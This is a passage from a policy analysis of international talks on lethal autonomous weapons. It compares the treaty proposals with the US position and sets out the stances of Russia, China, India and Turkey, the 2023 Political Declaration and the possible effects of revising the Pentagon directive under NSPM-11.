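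Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW by majority vote, as governments did when they banned antipersonnel mines in 1997. The obvious weakness of this plan is that the leading military powers might not join. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty, though it still made mines much harder to sell and to defend in public. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left it because they fear Russia. Their withdrawals suggest that a treaty on autonomous weapons would be hardest to maintain where armies most wanted to use them.

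### The case for existing law and national policy

The United States argues that the law of war already covers every weapon and that countries should make detailed rules themselves. In its strongest form, this is a serious argument, because the 2023 directive specifies who must approve a weapon, what testers must check and what training operators need, and 128 countries with very different armies would struggle to agree on rules that detailed.

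A broad treaty that judged weapons by their autonomy alone could also ban some of the safer ones, such as the Phalanx gun, which saves lives by defending ships against missiles. American diplomats have long argued that autonomy can make attacks more precise and reduce civilian casualties, though the evidence for that is mixed, as the Patriot accidents showed.

Nobody has a good way to verify compliance, either. Inspectors can count missiles, but two drones that look identical may run different software, and a soldier could install the autonomous version the night before an attack. A country that obeyed a treaty might therefore face one that secretly broke it. The treaty could require records of each attack, which would help investigators afterward, but governments would be reluctant to share them during a war.

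The argument is weaker on accountability. National policy works only if the government publishes it, follows it and admits its mistakes. The Pentagon has not disclosed whether any lethal autonomous weapon has passed its senior review, so other governments have little evidence that the review works.

### Russia, China, India and Turkey

Russia's position is close to the American one. Russia accepts that people must keep control of weapons but wants each state to decide how. It argues that existing law is sufficient and that highly automated weapons can strike more accurately, with fewer accidental attacks on civilians. It also opposes moving the subject to the General Assembly and voted against all three resolutions.

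China says it supports prohibiting some autonomous weapons, but it defines the unacceptable ones very narrowly. To qualify, a weapon must be lethal, operate without human intervention throughout its mission, be impossible to stop, attack indiscriminately and evolve by learning on its own. Few armies would want a weapon that nobody could stop, so China could agree to this ban without giving up much. China would permit other autonomous weapons as long as people can keep them under control. It abstained on the 2023 and 2025 resolutions.

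India voted against the 2023 resolution. It considers a binding treaty premature and wants to keep the discussions in the CCW, where all the main military powers take part. It has also long resisted arms-control rules that restrict poorer countries' access to technology with civilian uses.

In September, Turkey, which makes the Kargu-2 drone, accepted the Geneva text only on the understanding that it created no new obligations and should not become a step toward a treaty. Turkey also said that weapons may carry out autonomous functions within limits that a person has authorized, and that no country should have to share source code or training data. Verifying compliance with a treaty would probably require some access of that kind.

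### The directive as a diplomatic model

The United States tried to turn its national policy into an international standard. In February 2023, three weeks after Kathleen Hicks signed the reissued directive, it launched a *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* at a summit in The Hague. More than 50 countries eventually endorsed it.

The declaration is not binding, and it covers all military AI. Much of it will be familiar from the directive:

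- Lawyers review new capabilities.
- Senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, including weapons.
- Personnel get enough training to avoid automation bias.
- Testers check that a system works as intended throughout its life.
- Engineers make it possible to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves.

The first version also called for "appropriate levels of human judgment," the directive's central standard. The version that other countries joined in November 2023 keeps procedures from the directive but calls only for personnel to exercise "appropriate care." It also omits the first version's promise to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

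Russia, China and India did not endorse the declaration. It may have helped American allies write better policies, but it placed no limits on the countries the Pentagon worries about most.

The Hague meeting was the first in a series of summits on responsible military AI. The United States endorsed the documents from that summit and the next, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only about 35 of 85 participating countries signed the final declaration, which was voluntary. Neither the United States nor China signed, although the United States had promoted voluntary standards as the alternative to a treaty.

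### Has the order to rewrite the directive changed anything abroad?

No public evidence links NSPM-11 to the American position in Geneva. The memorandum's sentence on autonomous weapons does not mention the talks or give diplomats any instructions.

The dates are also evidence against a simple connection. The United States voted against the General Assembly resolution in December 2025 and refused to sign the summit declaration in February 2026, before Trump signed NSPM-11 in June. The cuts of 4 September came a day after the directive's deadline, but the CCW's parties had fixed the dates of that session in 2025.

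One diplomat's account is slightly more consistent with a connection between NSPM-11 and the American position. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that a senior diplomat said in early September that this position had hardened over the previous six months. NSPM-11 was signed during that period, but about three months after it began. Two other diplomats said that the United States had formally approached at least six countries to back its position on the draft, and one of the two diplomats took this as a sign that it wanted a consensus.

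The East Asia Institute in South Korea, which ifeng quotes, attributed the cooperation between the United States and Russia to the Trump administration's skepticism of international oversight and Russia's distrust of Western-led rules. This is plausible and would also explain the earlier votes, but the institute was inferring motives from behavior. The same skepticism could have led to both NSPM-11 and the US diplomacy without either having caused the other.

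### What a new text could do

A looser directive would damage the American argument, though perhaps less than critics expect. The argument rests on national policy and on the existing law of war, which Hegseth cannot change by signing a directive. American diplomats can also block a decision in the CCW without persuading anyone. The damage would be greater among allies, because the United States would struggle to convince Germany or France that a treaty is unnecessary after removing the safeguards that were supposed to make it so. But both countries had already called for negotiations in 2025, when the 2023 directive was not under revision.

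Deleting the human-judgment clause would be particularly awkward for the United States because in September it joined the consensus on a report affirming that complying with the law requires human control and judgment. Other delegations could cite that statement against American diplomats until 2028.

A looser text alone would probably do little to speed up an arms race. Russia deployed the V2U drone more than a year before NSPM-11, and jamming in Ukraine gives both armies a strong reason to build weapons that work without a radio link. The 2023 directive already permits autonomous weapons, so rivals would not learn much from a slightly more permissive version. They are more likely to respond to the Autonomous Warfare Command, the $74 billion request for drones and the weapons that American forces actually deploy. A new directive could add to the race if it visibly sped up those deployments,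 but nobody can judge whether it would without seeing the text.

There is more evidence on whether other countries would adopt a firmer text, but it is mixed. More than 50 countries endorsed a declaration modeled partly on American policy, and the Geneva definition distinguishes a chosen group from a class of targets much as the directive does. So other governments adopt American ideas, at least when they are voluntary and fairly undemanding. But the main rivals of the United States were among the countries that did not endorse the declaration, and they would have even less reason to copy a demanding rule, such as making every drone stop when it loses contact.

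A firmer directive might also spread safeguards through exports. If the Pentagon required a drone to have an abort function or keep records of each attack, the American company that made it might sell the same drone to Poland or Japan, because making two versions costs more. The buyer would get the safeguards without agreeing to any rule, though it could ask the company to remove them.
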